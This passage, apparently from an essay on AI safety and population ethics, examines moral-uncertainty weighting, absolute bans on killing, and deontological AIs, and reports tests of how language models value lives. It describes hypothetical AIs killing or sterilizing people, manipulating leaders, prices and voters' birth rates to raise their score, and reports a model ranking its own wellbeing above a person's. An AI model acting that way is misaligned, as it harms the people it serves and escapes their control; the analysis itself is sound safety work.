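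However, changing the scale only delays the point at which the total view decides the AI's choice as the population grows. Suppose everyone alive has a welfare of 100, and the AI is considering the birth of a child who would have 60. On the total view, the birth is a gain of 60 however many people there are. On the average view, it is a loss, but the loss shrinks as the population grows. In the table, the AI is 99% sure of the average view.

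| People already alive | Total view, weighted at 1% | Average view, weighted at 99% | Expected value of the birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.6 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| 65 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | +0.6 | −0.04 | +0.56 |
| 8 billion | +0.6 | almost 0 | +0.6 |

Giving the average view's units a million times as much weight moves the break-even point to about 66 million people, still far below the world's population.

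The total view can also outweigh views that count only people who already exist. Greaves and Ord imagine that everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, the sacrifice is 99 times as good on the total view as it is bad on the other view. An AI would demand the sacrifice even if it thought the total view only about 1% as likely as the other. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million to 1.

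Critical-level views complicate this, because the stakes they assign also grow in step with the population. Greaves and Ord show that an AI unsure about the critical level behaves as if it were certain of the weighted average. If it gives equal weight to levels of 0 and 10, it acts as if the level were 5. If it gave a lot of weight to very high levels, it could strongly oppose births that the total view favours.

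When the AI adds up welfare, it averages the possible values of the dead in the same way. If it gives equal weight to 0 and −10, it counts a dead person at −5, so killing Cal raises the total if he is at −8 but not if he is at −3. Uncertainty therefore leads to another floor rule, with the same incentives as any other.

*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) points out that asymmetric views are unbounded too. In the earlier example of 1,000 children, the result was a gain of 59,350 on the total view and a loss of 50 on an asymmetric view that counts only the bad lives. If the two views use the same units, the total view determines the AI's choice unless the AI gives that view less than about a 0.08% chance of being right. A larger population doesn't change this threshold, because both numbers grow in proportion. If a larger share of the children would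 have bad lives, the asymmetric view could determine the choice instead.

Designers could instead rescale the theories to give them equal influence, for example by making the gap between the best and worst outcomes the same size on every theory. This makes it harder for one theory to dominate, but the result can depend on which outcomes the designers include in the comparison. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see the total view's dominance as an argument against maximizing expected moral value. They also set aside theories that leave outcomes unranked, so their result doesn't apply directly to Eckersley's partial orders.

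### A ban on killing

If no score is safe to maximize, the designer could forbid some actions whatever their score. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints. Its main argument is that an AI that concludes it should kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to have gone wrong than to have found what people really want. A ban on killing would also stop an AI from killing people to make room for happier beings.

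Barrington also considers protecting humanity by training the AI to believe that some group of humans is more valuable than any number of happier beings, but rejects this approach. If the belief is false, a capable AI may discover that. If the designer makes the belief too strong to give up, it may distort the AI's other beliefs. For example, the AI might decide that humans are valuable because of their DNA and replace them with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. A ban on replacing humans needs no false belief, because the AI can accept that replacing them with happier beings would be better and still refuse to do it.

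A ban needs a rule about risk, since almost any action has some chance of killing someone. On Barrington's proposal, the AI first calculates how badly each option is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and chooses the option with the smallest violation, considering welfare only to break ties. Suppose each killing counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% chance of killing one person counts as −0.01, which rounds to 0, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 1% chance of killing 100 people counts as −1, so the AI won't take that risk, however large the benefit, if another option rounds to 0.

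This can lead to odd choices. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew whether the loaded chamber was in position, he should not fire either way. Since he doesn't know, the risk is only 1% and rounds to 0, so he should fire if enough lives are at stake. Barrington accepts this result and argues that it isn't irrational for someone who cares about duties as well as outcomes.

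The case also shows that the ban treats killing and letting die very differently. If Ronnie were certain that firing would kill Amber, the ban would forbid it no matter how many other deaths it would prevent. An AI with the same duties would let a city die rather than kill one person. That might be acceptable in a safeguard, but the ban also leaves the AI's underlying objective unchanged. If the AI counts death as zero and Cal is at −3, it still counts his death as a gain. The ban forbids it to poison him but allows it to leave his pneumonia untreated. Adding an absolute duty to save lives would prevent this, but the AI would then keep patients alive against their will, as it would with a very low floor.

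A ban on killing doesn't cover births. An AI whose objective scored higher if happier machines replaced people could prevent anyone from having children and wait for everyone to die naturally. Banning it from preventing births would be difficult, because so many policies affect births. If a housing policy lowered the chance of having a child by 0.1 percentage points for each of 10 million couples, it would prevent about 10,000 births. That is too many to ignore, so under such a ban the AI could hardly recommend any policy that made family life slightly more expensive.

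Barrington acknowledges that a ban on killing must also cover loopholes, such as making people's lives so miserable that they kill themselves. Barrington also acknowledges that the AI could split one large risk into many small ones. With the rounding above, a 4% chance of killing someone counts as 0, but ten such risks add up to about a 34% chance of at least one death. Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as the AI takes more risks. That seems workable for a single system that keeps good records, but harder if thousands of copies each take one small risk.

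### Would an AI that followed moral duties be safe?

A ban on killing is one part of *deontology*, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI that followed such a theory could still be unsafe, since it might try to end human reproduction.

On a common view, reasons not to harm people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. Suppose a child's life would contain 100 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. If harms weigh ten times as much as benefits, creating the child counts as 100 − 200 = −100, so having children looks wrong even when almost anyone would be glad to have the life in question. Some theories reach the same conclusion by appealing to consent. Having a child exposes it to serious harms it never agreed to, whereas someone who never exists has no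 rights to violate.

Most deontologists think duties apply to one's own actions, so an AI that disapproved of having children wouldn't necessarily stop other people from having them. But it might expect people to use it to settle other planets or create vast numbers of digital minds, and count its help as its own future wrongdoing. If it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, killing about 10 billion people now could look better than helping to create 10²³ later. D'Alessandro thinks that even an AI that also refused to do wrong in the meantime might consider painless sterilization permissible.

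Such an AI could also act without force. It might persuade a small group of leaders that having children is wrong, or buy up a large share of vital resources and price them so high that few people could afford a family. D'Alessandro argues that extinction would still be a tragedy if people chose it under this kind of pressure.

Philosophers who defend these theories need not want humanity to die out. Most people would take that conclusion as evidence that their theory was wrong, but D'Alessandro points out that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. The argument applies less to milder versions of deontology. If harms weigh only twice as much as benefits, the child's life counts as 100 − 40 = 60, and having the child is permissible. D'Alessandro replies that the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles one that simply seeks the best outcome.

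D'Alessandro also doubts that absolute bans would easily fix the problem. A ban on every act above some level of risk gives the AI no reason to prefer causing a thousand deaths to causing extinction when it can't avoid both. Barrington's version handles this case because it compares the expected number of killings. But if the AI's moral theory requires it to discourage births and an added rule forbids that, it is unclear what the AI should do. I think this is a good argument against relying on a moral theory to keep an AI safe, but a weaker one against a ban on mass killing, which would still rule out the worst of these plans.

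### Leaving the decision to people

Leaving decisions to the people concerned works best for adults who can say whether they want to go on living. For births, the child can't be consulted, so the obvious people to ask are the parents. A rule that left the choice to them would need to limit how much the AI could influence them through advice or prices.

A designer could instead have the AI ask the public what kind of population it should aim for. According to Eckersley, this doesn't escape the impossibility theorems, because people's answers to a series of choices will contain the same conflicts as the principles. Any complete ranking the AI builds from those answers will still break some of the principles. Eckersley also warns that combining living people's preferences could lead to what economists call a dictatorship of the present, in which the interests of later generations can't change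 the result.

The answer also depends on whom the AI asks. *Utility Engineering* proposes rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public. Its experiment simulated the assembly using profiles sampled from US census data. The method reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside its training. But such an assembly represents only people living in one country at one time, and an AI that affected births everywhere would need a much wider group.

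Including the unborn is harder, because the designer has to choose between population theories to decide who gets a vote. Suppose 100 living people vote on a policy that would lead to 900 births, and a trustee casts one vote for each possible child. If all the children would have good lives, the trustee might vote for the policy 900 times and outvote everyone alive. If only children who will be born whatever happens get a vote, these 900 get none. The first method resembles the total view, and the second resembles Singer's prior-existence view.

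An AI that scored higher when people voted a certain way could change who votes, even if it were forbidden to kill anyone. Suppose 60 people oppose its preferred policy and 40 support it. If the supporters' 20 couples have three children each, the opponents' 30 couples have one each, and the children share their parents' views, supporters will have 60 of the 90 votes in the next generation. The AI could bring this about by making housing cheap where supporters live and expensive where opponents live. It would have no reason to do this if its score didn't depend on how people voted, but then it would need some other reason to carry out their decision.

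### What current models prefer

Developers who leave these questions open may still end up with a model that trades some lives off against others. *Utility Engineering* tested 23 language models by repeatedly asking them to choose between two outcomes, with no other answer allowed. The researchers varied the number of lives in each outcome and fitted a curve to the answers to work out how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as equal to about ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

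The formula *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives, often fitted the answers very well. On such a curve, going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds only as much value as going from 10 to 100, while a plain sum would make it worth ten times as much. So these answers don't look like those of a model that maximizes total welfare.

The unequal values are hard to interpret. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o. The model again ranked some countries above others when it had to favour one side, but it answered "No preference" for every pair when it had that option. This is good evidence that the forced choice produced much of the inequality. But some real decisions have no neutral option. An AI that assigns a single donor organ has to give it to someone, and unless it uses a lottery, a slight preference could determine who lives.

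Other tests cover moral principles or smaller stakes. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that language models tend to strongly reject harming some people for the greater good but strongly endorse helping everyone impartially. This combination matches neither ordinary people's answers nor standard moral theories. It resembles a welfare objective with a ban on harm, though answers about dilemmas are weak evidence of what a model would do. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models differ on how much compensation people in different countries should get for a one-hour delay. Differences in wages and living costs could justify some of this variation, but some models were also much more sensitive to wording than others.

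*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences also depend on the task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given the same choices on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, including lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5, so a rate of ten lives to one could become about four to one or 25 to one. The paper also cites an Anthropic system card which found that a model's preferences in a narrow test about welfare shifted substantially with who asked and how. A developer who checked how a model values lives in one kind of task would therefore have to check again before using it for another.
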